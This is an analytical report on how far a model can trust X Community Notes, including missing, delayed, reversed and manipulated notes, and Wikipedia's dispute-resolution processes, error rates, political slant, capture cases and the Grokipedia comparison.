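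A crowd that disagrees with a fact-checker may be right. Suppose the crowd and the fact-checker are each right about 85% of a set of yes-or-no claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on only 74.5% of the claims, so a study that treated the fact-checker as infallible would underestimate the crowd's accuracy. If the two always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every claim, and the study would report 100% accuracy for a crowd that was wrong 15% of the time.

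Reviewers in the vaccine study disagreed much less, agreeing on accuracy 96% of the time before they discussed their differences. This makes the 97% figure more credible than most of its kind, but it also suggests that the study covered a subject on which competent people seldom disagree about accuracy.

The vaccine sample also contained only notes that had passed the filter, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of unpublished drafts. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly dated a video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. X never published the note, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error. A model that finds a draft in X's public data, or in a screenshot, can't assume that it is as reliable as a published note. The vaccine figure also dates from 2023 and may not apply to notes written by AI bots,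 which were contributing about 10% of notes by November 2025.

### The kinds of claim these studies cover

Most of the evidence concerns events and other checkable facts. In Wack and Warren's data, about 90% of the questions Grok answered were about whether a stated fact was true, another 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic, and nearly 5% were about quotations. A measured likelihood ratio makes the most sense for claims like these, though the estimates still vary widely.

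The vaccine study shows that published notes can report well-established scientific findings accurately. It provides little evidence about notes on questions that researchers still dispute, such as whether social media has caused the rise in teenage depression. Reviewers scoring a note on such a question would have to judge whether it described the evidence fairly, and they might well disagree.

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who generally thought notes suited low-stakes claims but complex or contentious ones needed professionals. The fact-checkers have an interest in this conclusion because platforms have been replacing them with notes. But it is plausible, since contentious claims often need specialist knowledge and raters find it hardest to agree on them.

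None of these studies measured accuracy separately for disputes over definitions. Fact-checkers' disagreements may partly reflect such disputes, but measuring agreement with fact-checkers can't establish whose definition was right. The studies also provide no evidence about value judgements. Allen and colleagues removed 299 of the 796 articles they received from Facebook because the headline and opening sentence contained no claim of fact.

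## Missing, late, reversed and manipulated notes

A missing note under a post on X gives a model almost no evidence about whether the post is true. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, published a study of posts that spread false claims about the coming US midterm elections. One claimed that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 13 of the posts carried a note and 93.1% did not. These figures imply a sample of about 188 posts.

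### The value of silence

Suppose 93.1% of false posts have no note, and almost no true posts have one. A missing note then has a likelihood ratio of 0.931, so it lowers a 50% probability that a post is false only to about 48%, and an 80% probability to 79%. Notes would have to appear on about 89% of false posts for a missing note to lower the probability from 50% to 10%.

NewsGuard calculated its figure from posts about one election that it had picked out as false, so the figure isn't a rate for X as a whole. It also counts posts rather than claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims went unflagged, which suggests that the other four claims had a note on at least one post. A model that searches for other posts making the same claim will sometimes find a note that is missing from the post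 it was given.

An earlier study gave a lower figure, 74%. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that tracks online speech, found no accurate note displayed on 209 of 283 misleading posts about US elections, as Fortune (2024) reported. Truong and colleagues describe the 2024 sample as posts for which somebody had already written an accurate note. Those posts were more likely to end up displaying one, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that coverage has got worse.

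Coverage also differs between platforms. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Notes appeared on 20.5% of those posts on X and 3.0% of those on Instagram.

| False or misleading posts | Share with a note | A 50% suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, fact-checked by AFP | 3.0% | 49% |
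| X, 2026 midterms | 6.9% | 48% |
| X, fact-checked by AFP | 20.5% | 44% |
| X, 2024 elections | 26% | 43% |

The last column assumes that true posts never carry notes, which makes silence as informative as it can be.

Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme did, and that its system is still young. It may well be right about the volume, since its contributors may be annotating posts other than those AFP checks. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that 6,519 notes were published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. About a quarter concerned US politics, and some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta used to exempt from fact-checking. But many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context, so the number of notes overstates the number of corrections.

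Meta's dashboard links to only about 40 recent notes. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, said in March 2026 that the company had promised to publish data comparable to X's. Until it does, a model that finds no note on an Instagram post can't determine whether nobody wrote one or raters rejected one.

### Late and deadlocked notes

Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published 8.3% of the notes contributors submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. The share peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025. The rate for human authors seems to have stayed low since then. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the American think tank R Street, found that X published 18.0% of AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for notes by people.

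*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,791 English notes on health posts up to August 2025. The median wait was 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for a first verdict of helpful or not helpful. A quarter of first notes appeared within 3.4 hours. When a user asks about a health post an hour after it went up, the absence of a note is even weaker evidence than the table suggests, because few posts have had time to get one.

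Wu and colleagues found that 87.9% of these notes never got a verdict and stayed at "needs more ratings". Some had attracted too few raters. Others, as R Street explains, may have dozens of ratings, but a filter holds them back because the early ratings split sharply along ideological lines. Someone who reads the label literally would assume that these notes also had too few raters.

A model with access to X's public data can see unpublished drafts, which ordinary users can't. On average, a draft calling a post misleading is a reason to be more suspicious of the post, even if the draft was never published. In Wack and Warren's data, about 18.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 8.5% of those it judged true had only unpublished drafts calling them misleading. Finding such a draft would raise a 50% estimate that a post is false to about 69%, while finding no draft at all would lower it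 to 45%. Grok's mistakes affect these figures, and a draft can also be wrong, like the one that misdated the Boston protest.

In a case from Los Angeles, the rating process stalled completely on a question with a public answer. After the mayoral primary of 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, the main conservative challenger, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Over the two updates Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

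DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results. The Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had also reviewed the records and called the claim false. By 10 June, X had published none of the 60 notes. They had plenty of ratings, but a tracking tool classified nearly all as lacking consensus.

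DiResta concludes that when one political side is motivated to believe a rumour, party-line disagreement can act as a veto on a basic fact-check. This is the most natural reading of the case, and the scoring formula would produce this result if one camp rejected the corrections regardless of their sources. But she worked from the notes and their status histories, which record the deadlock but not the raters' reasons. Some raters may have been judging a narrower claim, because the screenshot was genuine. One of X's own AI-drafted notes made that mistake, at first confirming that the feed had shown Pratt with no new votes. A single case, chosen because the system failed, also can't show how often this happens.

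A model asked about the rumour should have ignored the absence of a note and checked the county's results. It also should not have counted the corrections as 51 separate pieces of evidence, since many of them relied on the same few records.

### Notes that disappear

Some notes disappear after X displays them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024, and 30.2% later lost their displayed status. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by verified users and people with many followers. Notes on science and the economy were less likely to disappear.

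Publication changes who rates a note and how. In the hours around a note's first appearance, the number of ratings rose by 39%, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. Raters whose past ratings resembled the note author's became more favourable, while those whose past ratings opposed the author's became less so. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the opposing raters, helpfulness scores rose more for the notes that had disappeared than for those that had stayed visible.

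*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* concludes that notes disappear less because of their quality than because of polarised or strategic rating. The rerun is weak support for this, because removing the people most likely to object would raise a note's score whether they were biased or right. Chance could also explain some reversals, since some notes get through because their early raters happened to like them, and later raters then lower the score. Better evidence is that opposing raters turned against notes that cited high-quality websites, which is hard to explain as a reaction to poor sourcing. The researchers accept that their data can't separate individual bias from partisan disagreement or coordinated manipulation, and they didn't check whether the vanished notes were accurate.

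A removed note may therefore be nearly as reliable as one that is still up. Suppose that 90% of notes are accurate when X first displays them, and that later ratings remove 28% of the accurate ones and 50% of the inaccurate ones, which gives the observed overall removal rate of 30.2%. In this hypothetical case, 83% of the removed notes are accurate, compared with 93% of those that remain. A model that finds a removed note should read its source before concluding anything from the removal.

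### The influence of very active raters

About 20% of raters gave some 80% of the ratings in X's data from 2021 to 2025, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reran X's published code without the ratings from the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. As a result, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their published status, and another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status.

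Removing 10,000 raters, less than 1% of the total, changed far more. Only 69% of the notes rated "not helpful" in either run had that status in both. Many notes therefore sit close to a threshold, but the busy raters didn't necessarily push them to the wrong side of it, since removing anyone's ratings leaves the algorithm with less information. Removing the same number of ratings at random would help show how much of the change depends on which raters are removed.

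Nudo and colleagues also report that the most active tenth of raters is more polarised than the rest and leans Republican. They infer a rater's politics from whose posts she defends, which can mislead. A rater who approves every correction she sees, 70 on posts by Republicans and 30 on posts by Democrats, scores −0.4 on their scale from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican), although she has treated both parties alike. This flaw can't explain why the busiest raters lean Republican, because it pushes scores toward the Democratic end whenever most corrections are on Republicans' posts.

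### Partisan rating and flagging

Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied the Birdwatch pilot in 2022. *Consensus Stability* reports their finding that contributors were more likely to rate a note unhelpful if its author belonged to the other political side, and tended to write notes on the other side's posts. If people don't approve a good note because they dislike its author's politics, the bridging algorithm can't supply the missing approval.

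*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that posts by Republicans received 2.3 times as many published notes calling them misleading as posts by Democrats did. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where one of the three researchers works, the study covered notes and posts in English from January 2023 to June 2024.

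Two steps contribute about equally to the imbalance. Contributors wrote 60% of their notes on Republicans' posts, 1.5 times as many as on Democrats' posts. X then published 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts, again a ratio of about 1.5. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* still found a gap in publication after adjusting for topic, follower numbers and other differences between the accounts.

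The researchers favour the explanation that Republicans share more misleading content. They argue that political bias can't account for their result because a published note needs approval from people who usually disagree. They also found no meaningful surplus of Republicans among X's users. The links that American politicians post provide separate evidence. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* used two databases of website ratings, and according to one of them, untrustworthy sites made up 11.3% of Republicans' links in 2020 to 2022, compared with 0.3% of Democrats'. However, someone who suspects fact-checkers of bias will probably suspect the people who rate websites too.

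The rival explanation, bias among contributors, is plausible for the first step because contributors choose which posts to annotate. *Consensus Stability* cites a study of the button that lets ordinary users request a note. The study found that requests disproportionately target Democrats' posts, while contributors annotate Republicans' posts more often. Apparently, people with different politics find different posts suspicious.

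Bias is a less convincing explanation of the second step. If contributors were flagging Republicans' posts on weaker grounds, we would expect raters to reject more of those notes, but they rejected fewer. This argument assumes that raters apply the same standard to both parties, which is uncertain. Notes on left-leaning users' posts were also more likely to disappear after publication. Those notes may have been worse, or raters who sympathised with the posters may have been quicker to vote them down. A real difference in sharing probably explains part of the 2.3, but the evidence doesn't show that bias played no part.

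Researchers could separate the explanations by drawing a random sample of posts from each party, matched by topic and number of views, and having a politically mixed panel check them without knowing who wrote them. If bias were responsible, false posts by Republicans would get notes more often than equally false posts by Democrats. Researchers could also show raters the same post and note with the author's party switched.

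The answer determines whether a model can use the same likelihood ratio for both parties. If the only difference is that Republicans share more falsehoods, a note is about equally strong evidence that a post is false for either party. If contributors are harder on Republicans, true posts by Republicans attract more notes than true posts by Democrats, so a note on a Republican's post is weaker evidence that it is false. The answer matters less if the model can read the note and open its source.

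### Testing the algorithm with simulated raters

Nobody knows how helpful a real note truly is, so the algorithm's mistakes are hard to count. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated both notes and raters. They gave each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and a political position, and each of 10,750 raters a leniency and a political position. They generated about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly as the ratings on X, and ran X's published code on them. They counted a note as deserving publication if its true values met the basic rule.

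They measured four error rates that are easy to confuse. For example, an algorithm given 1,000 notes, 200 of them helpful, might publish 110 of the helpful notes and 40 of the others.

| Error rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Share of helpful notes that stay unpublished | 90 of 200, or 45% |
| Infiltration | Share of unhelpful notes that get published | 40 of 800, or 5% |
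| Pollution | Share of published notes that are unhelpful | 40 of 150, or 27% |
| Waste | Share of unpublished notes that are helpful | 90 of 850, or 11% |

An algorithm can thus block 95% of unhelpful notes and still publish a collection in which more than a quarter are unhelpful.

When every simulated rater rated every note and nobody was polarised, the algorithm worked well, with 1.3% suppression and 7% pollution. With ratings as sparse as those on X, it suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes in the conditions tested, although the paper's discussion gives 30–40% for the most favourable one. Suppression passed 80% when raters varied widely in leniency, and pollution approached 80% when the notes were highly polarised. In the favourable case the errors were mostly mild, because the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than a perfect selection would have been.

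The researchers then added bad-faith raters, who marked down notes they could see were helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. X's filter for unreliable raters couldn't prevent this, because once enough raters distort the provisional results, those raters no longer look unreliable.

Bad-faith raters who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes by political side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Such a campaign would show in the publication rate for the targeted side's notes, which fell from around 20% to 1%. The absence of a note would also mean different things for the two sides, because false posts that the suppressed notes would have corrected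 would stay unmarked.

A simulation can't show how many people on X act in bad faith, or whether they would do so as consistently as simulated raters. This one generated ratings from the same formula that the algorithm uses to interpret them, and its raters differed along a single political dimension. Real raters also disagree in other ways, which would probably make the algorithm's task harder. However, the simulation tested the basic publication rule, and X has since added further checks. Helpfulness in the simulation is a number the researchers assigned, not a measure of truth, so 80% pollution doesn't mean that 80% of notes are false. The check of published vaccine notes found very few inaccurate ones. The simulation is best read as a test of the algorithm under stated assumptions, and the 12% is not a forecast for X.

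### A reported influence operation

There is one reported case of an organised attempt to influence notes during an election. The news site Indicator found that a small group of accounts worked together during the 2024 UK election to get corrective notes removed from posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates. Notes disappeared from 84 posts at a higher rate than usual. Nobody has established who organised this, and the parties and X did not respond to requests for comment.

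The group's objections weren't always wrong, and its efforts didn't always succeed. It is also hard to say how many of the notes would have disappeared anyway, since notes on political posts by prominent people are among the least stable. But the case does show that people can deliberately try to get a note removed. When a note disappears from a candidate's post during a campaign, its disappearance gives a model little evidence that the note was wrong, and X's public record of notes and ratings may still contain the source the note cited.

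## How Wikipedia settles disputes and how reliable the result is

Wikipedia editors who disagree have to give their reasons in public, and the losing side can usually read why it lost. Reaching a decision this way usually takes longer than settling the status of a note on X, where raters never have to answer one another.

### From a first edit to arbitration

Suppose the article on a dam collapse gives the government's death toll of 40. An editor changes this to 65, citing a newspaper investigation, and a second editor reverts her change, restoring the old text. By custom, she then goes to the talk page instead of reverting him. An editor who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours can expect a block, even if her figure is correct.

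Either of them can tag the passage in the meantime. *I Beg to Differ* (2021) explains that these tags warn readers that editors dispute the accuracy or neutrality of an article, a section or a single phrase. A model that repeats the sentence without its tag omits a clear sign that the sentence isn't settled. If the two editors can't agree on the talk page, they can ask a volunteer to mediate, provided they can show they have recently discussed the matter at length.

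Editors in a dispute can also open a request for comment (RfC). One of them writes a short, neutral question, such as whether the article should give 40, 65 or both, and software notifies editors who have signed up to hear about disputes of that kind. Discussion usually runs for about 30 days. Editors may not recruit only people likely to agree with them, a practice Wikipedians call canvassing.

Say 20 editors reply, of whom 12 want the article to give only the government's figure and eight want it to include the newspaper's as well. The uninvolved editor who closes the discussion finds that seven of the 12 gave no reason except that the newspaper hates the government. Because the newspaper has a good reputation for accuracy, he discounts those seven comments and rules that the article should give both figures. Editors who think he misread the discussion can ask for a review of the closure.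 Still, a lot depends on his judgment, and it would be a mistake to treat the result as the judgment of all 20 participants when most of them opposed it.

*Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (Im, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) covers 7,316 RfCs from seven years of the English Wikipedia, about a third of which went stale without a resolution. The researchers also interviewed ten editors who often close RfCs. The usual causes of failure were a badly framed question, prolonged bickering between a few people, and too little interest from anyone else. The researchers could predict with 75% accuracy which RfCs would go stale, and did nearly as well using only the first week of discussion. Some failures therefore have more to do with how a discussion starts than with how evenly the evidence is balanced. Even a formal closure may leave the issue open. On Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database,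 an uninvolved editor can close a discussion without consensus (*Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction*, 2023).

If the two editors keep fighting, the dispute may reach the Arbitration Committee, whose members the editors elect. The committee can ban either of them from the site or the topic, but it won't decide between 40 and 65. Its rulings on conduct still affect content because they determine who can keep arguing. In January 2025, for example, it barred eight editors from writing about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (2014) points out that several language editions have no such committee. Their last resort is usually a noticeboard where administrators decide, which doesn't help much when the complaint is about the administrators.

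### What the rules let editors conclude

Because Wikipedia bans original research, the editor who wants to change the death toll can't base the change on her own count of graves in the town. She also can't combine two sources to reach a conclusion that neither states. If one report says that the dam lacked an inspection certificate and another says that uncertified dams often fail, she can't write that the missing certificate explains the collapse.

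The rule of due weight then gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not among editors or the public. If nearly every reliable source gives 40 and one serious investigation gives 65, the article should lead with 40 and mention the investigation. If the higher figure appears only on a blog, the article should leave it out.

Editors argue constantly about which sources are reliable, and they record the results in a list of "perennial sources". Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, count 880 web domains on the English Wikipedia's list. The ratings run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" and "generally unreliable" to "deprecated" and "blacklisted". The ratings discourage citations of poor sources but don't always prevent them, since 21.8% of the articles in the comparison cite at least one generally unreliable source. The list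 is also a product of procedural consensus. Editors used RfCs to deprecate the *Daily Mail* and to rate Fox News's political coverage generally unreliable, and those decisions now affect thousands of later disputes without being argued again.

A Wikipedia verdict thus reflects what accepted sources say, and it can't be much more reliable than those sources. Suppose that editors report the sources' view faithfully 95% of the time. On yes-or-no questions where the sources are right 98% of the time, the article will be right about 93% of the time. If the sources are right only 70% of the time, the article will be right about 68% of the time, and perfectly faithful editors would raise that only to 70%. Better discussion can't make up for unreliable sources unless it leads editors to replace them.

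The choice of sources can also tilt an article politically even when every editor follows the rules. Yang and Colavizza, in *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*, found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news outlets that the English Wikipedia cites, even after accounting for the outlets' factual reliability. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger wants to abolish source blacklists for this reason. Editors reply that without shared ratings they would have to argue about the same tabloid on every talk page. Both problems are real. Source ratings also make articles harder for a model to interpret, because an outlet may be absent due to its standing rating rather than a judgment about the particular story.

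### Errors of fact

*Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005), published in *Nature*, is the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy. Giles sent specialists pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. The 42 usable reviews identified four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also listed 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in *Britannica* (about three). *Britannica* attacked the method, and *Nature* stood by it. The articles covered scientific subjects on which the specialists could recognise a mistake, so the result doesn't show how Wikipedia handles subjects on which specialists disagree. The test is now mainly of historical interest because both encyclopedias have changed a great deal since 2005.

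In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for mistakes without needing specialists by searching Wikipedia for facts that contradict each other. For example, a table dated the creation of the French title "Duke of Châtellerault" to 1492, the year its first holder was born, while another article correctly gave 1515.

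The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. An AI system flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent, and people confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample. Allowing for sampling error, the range is 1.6% to 5.0%. The 3.3% figure is a minimum estimate, because the system will have missed some contradictions. Contradictions were more common in history articles than in mathematics articles, and those in history typically involved numbers.

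The 3.3% counts facts that contradict something elsewhere on Wikipedia, so it isn't an error rate. If contradictory facts always came in pairs, only one of each pair would have to be wrong, and the rate of such errors could be as low as around 1.6%. The figure also leaves out mistakes that no other article contradicts. The study does show that a good deal of Wikipedia is wrong simply because nobody compared two pages, even on subjects that hardly anyone was arguing about, such as the Duke of Châtellerault. The contradictions also affect people who use Wikipedia as an answer key. In one well-known fact-checking dataset, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflicted with something elsewhere on the site.

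### Political slant

Greenstein and Zhu's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) measures the slant of about 28,000 articles on US politics by counting phrases. Members of Congress from the two parties use different expressions for the same thing, such as "estate tax" and "death tax", so an article's phrases indicate which party it sounds like. The early articles leaned Democratic on average. This lean shrank over Wikipedia's first decade, mostly because newer articles leaned the other way. Most articles kept roughly the slant they started with.

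Their later paper, *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and *Britannica*. Wikipedia's leaned further towards the Democrats, but the difference was smaller for articles that editors had revised more. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, and per word the two encyclopedias hardly differed in bias. The two papers are compatible if heavy revision reduces slant and most articles never get it. A reader therefore can't assume that a little-edited biography is as balanced as Wikipedia is overall. Articles that slant in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average.

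Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, used a language model to label the sentiment of Wikipedia passages that mention about 1,600 politically charged names and terms. The study found a mild to moderate tendency for these passages to portray right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones. The pattern held for American presidents, members of Congress and journalists, among others, but not for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

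Sentiment is an awkward measure of bias because an accurate article about a politician convicted of fraud will be negative. The difference could come from the editors, from the news outlets they cite, or from what the politicians did, and Rozado's method can't separate these. Sentiment would be better evidence if researchers compared politicians with similar records. Still, the finding is in the same direction as Greenstein and Zhu's phrase counts and the lean in cited news outlets. A model could justifiably treat the tone of an article about an American politician as weaker evidence than the dates and votes in it.

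Disagreement among editors seems to improve articles. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) estimated editors' politics from whether they mostly edited liberal or conservative articles, and checked the method with a survey. Across millions of edits, teams that mixed committed editors from both sides produced better articles than one-sided teams or teams of moderates. The effect was clearest for political articles but also appeared in articles on social issues and science. Mixed teams argued for longer on talk pages and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies.

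"Better" here means a higher score from software that predicts how Wikipedia's editors would grade an article. The software relies on features such as length, structure and references, so a well-organised article with a false central claim could score highly. Good articles may also attract a wider range of editors, which would produce the same correlation. The study supports the idea that opponents make each other document what they write, but it doesn't measure how often what they write is true.

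### Capture in two encyclopedias

Opponents can't help correct an article if they don't take part or soon give up. Grabowski and Klein (2023) examined 25 articles and nearly 300 related discussion pages in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*. The two historians argued that a small group of committed editors had spent years slanting the English Wikipedia's account of the Holocaust in Poland. They said the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to rescue Jews, and overstated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis.

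For about 15 years, Wikipedia reported that the Germans had run an extermination camp in Warsaw and gassed some 200,000 people there, most of them non-Jewish Poles. There was a concentration camp in Warsaw, but historians have found no evidence of mass gassing. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* exposed the error in 2019.

Piotr Konieczny, a sociologist and one of the editors the historians criticised, rejected the charge of deliberate distortion. He argued that the historians had relied on the version of events given by a banned editor who had feuded with the others for years. This may weaken their claims about motive, but the account of the Warsaw camp was false whatever the editors' motives. It survived because few knowledgeable people were watching the page, and presumably because few English-speaking editors could check Polish sources.

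The Arbitration Committee opened a case on its own initiative soon after the essay appeared, and in May 2023 it barred several editors from the topic. Klein objected that the committee had judged how the editors behaved towards each other and left the distortions alone. Its powers are largely limited to conduct, but it had already come close to ruling on content in 2019, when it required academic-quality sources for articles on Poland in the Second World War. Such a rule excludes many bad claims without the committee having to rule on whether they are true, though somebody still has to enforce it.

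The failure at the Croatian Wikipedia went further, because a group of like-minded administrators dominated the site and controlled its procedure for most of the 2010s. Under them, articles minimised the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War, and described its Jasenovac concentration camp as a labour camp. Editors who objected risked being blocked. In 2013 Croatia's education minister told students not to use the site.

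The wider Wikimedia community banned the leading administrator in 2020, and others in the group lost their powers. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, normally keeps out of editorial matters, but it commissioned an outside expert, who set out the history in a 2021 report. The correction came from within the Wikimedia movement, but it took about a decade. During that time, a model would have found the same kinds of talk pages, votes and policies as on any other Wikipedia.

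*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) examines why this happened to the Croatian edition and not to the Serbian, Bosnian or Serbo-Croatian ones, whose languages are mutually intelligible. It points to the Croatian edition's value to nationalists as a target, its closed attitude to new administrators, and its reliance on personal authority over formal rules. Four cases are too few to test this explanation, but it suggests that a model should assess each language edition separately, and that the English edition's good record is no reason to trust a small edition with few administrators.

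### The Gaza article and the choice of a definition

Both sides of the dispute over the "Gaza genocide" article could cite respectable sources and Wikipedia's own policies. The article's original title referred to allegations of genocide, and editors changed it after a formal discussion in July 2024. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says 'Gaza genocide' page lacked neutrality* (2025) reports that by autumn 2025 the article described, without attribution, Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". Jimmy Wales objected that the claim was "highly contested" and proposed the attributed wording described earlier.

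Wales had no power to impose it. According to Gizmodo, administrators had already locked the article over neutrality disputes before he commented on the talk page. Ynetnews' *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over 'Gaza genocide' page, citing anti-Israel bias* adds that the lock would stay until editors resolved them. His seniority brought him publicity, but the rules required him to offer sources and arguments like everyone else.

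The disagreement was about whose views count when editors apply due weight. Defenders of the wording cited genocide scholars, human rights organisations and a UN commission of inquiry, which concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide. They argued that a government's denial is evidence of a political dispute, not of a division among experts, and that an encyclopedia shouldn't let an accused state veto a description. Wales counted governments and legal bodies among those whose views made the claim contested. His supporters could add that the International Court of Justice, which was hearing South Africa's case against Israel, had not ruled.

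Each side had a reasonable rule. Giving scholars more weight than governments is normal practice on Wikipedia, and it protects articles on other atrocities from official denial. But scholars who study genocide don't all use the legal definition, and a reader who sees the word in Wikipedia's own voice may well take it as a legal finding. The article's wording is good evidence of which view editors thought the accepted sources favored on balance. It is weaker evidence that a court would find the required intent, and it can't show that an encyclopedia should use the legal definition. More editors or revisions would help in judging what the sources support, but would hardly help in deciding which definition to use.

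### The origin of COVID-19

The question of how COVID-19 originated has a true answer that does not depend on wording. The virus either passed from animals to people without laboratory involvement or escaped during research. The English Wikipedia's article on the laboratory-leak theory has reported that most scientists favour a natural origin.

Editors had to decide what kind of theory they were describing and which sources were good enough to describe it. In a request for comment (RfC) in February 2021, they reached no consensus on whether the leak theory was a conspiracy theory or a minority scientific view. Wikipedia requires especially strong sources, such as review articles in medical journals, for biomedical information. In another RfC that May, editors decided that the origin of a disease doesn't generally count as biomedical information, although genome sequences and similar evidence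 still do. The question of which sources to allow had a large effect on the outcome, because virology journals favoured a natural origin much more strongly than newspapers or intelligence agencies did.

Critics say that Wikipedia dismissed the serious possibility of a laboratory origin because its preferred sources had dismissed it. A good example is *The Washington Post*, which called the theory "debunked" in early 2020 and withdrew the word in a correction more than a year later. Editors who faithfully followed such reports would have repeated their overconfident claims. Critics also note that the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, though with low confidence, and that China has withheld data that might settle the question.

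Defenders reply that scientists have published their evidence for a natural origin, including the clustering of early cases around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, so others can examine it. The intelligence agencies disagree with each other, and they have published their conclusions but little of the evidence behind them. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural origin, but declined to rule out a laboratory leak until China provided more information.

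On balance, the defenders are right about what the article says now, and the critics are right that it once sounded too certain. A survey of 168 experts, published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2024, provides a rough check. On average, they gave a natural origin a probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. "Most scientists favour a natural origin" is therefore accurate, but a model that converted it into 99% confidence would be far more certain than the scientists. The sentence leaves out how much more likely they consider a natural origin, and Wikipedia's rules don't require editors to include that.

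### An encyclopedia without editors

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025, intended as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them, so no community has to agree. This makes Grokipedia a useful comparison, though an imperfect one because it started from Wikipedia's text.

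Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 99.8% of the Grokipedia articles available at launch. More than half were labeled as adapted from Wikipedia, and these closely resembled the originals. Some text was also copied without the label. For example, the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on an Indian power station both contain the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". When the two sites agree, a model should therefore treat them as one source unless it has reason to think otherwise.

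Where Grok had more freedom, its sources were worse by Wikipedia's standards. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that generally unreliable sources made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's, and that 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted site, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. This test favors Wikipedia, because it is based on a list that Wikipedia's editors wrote and try to follow. One of the two researchers also works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia Foundation. But independent ratings of web domains gave a similar result. Higher-quality domains received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

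Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia versions. Grokipedia's were longer but had about 21 references per thousand words, compared with 35 on Wikipedia. Among the pairs that differed most, the news outlets Grokipedia cited were further to the political right than Wikipedia's, mainly in articles on politics, history and religion. The study measured the outlets' political leanings but not the articles' accuracy. It has since been published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Trinity College Dublin.

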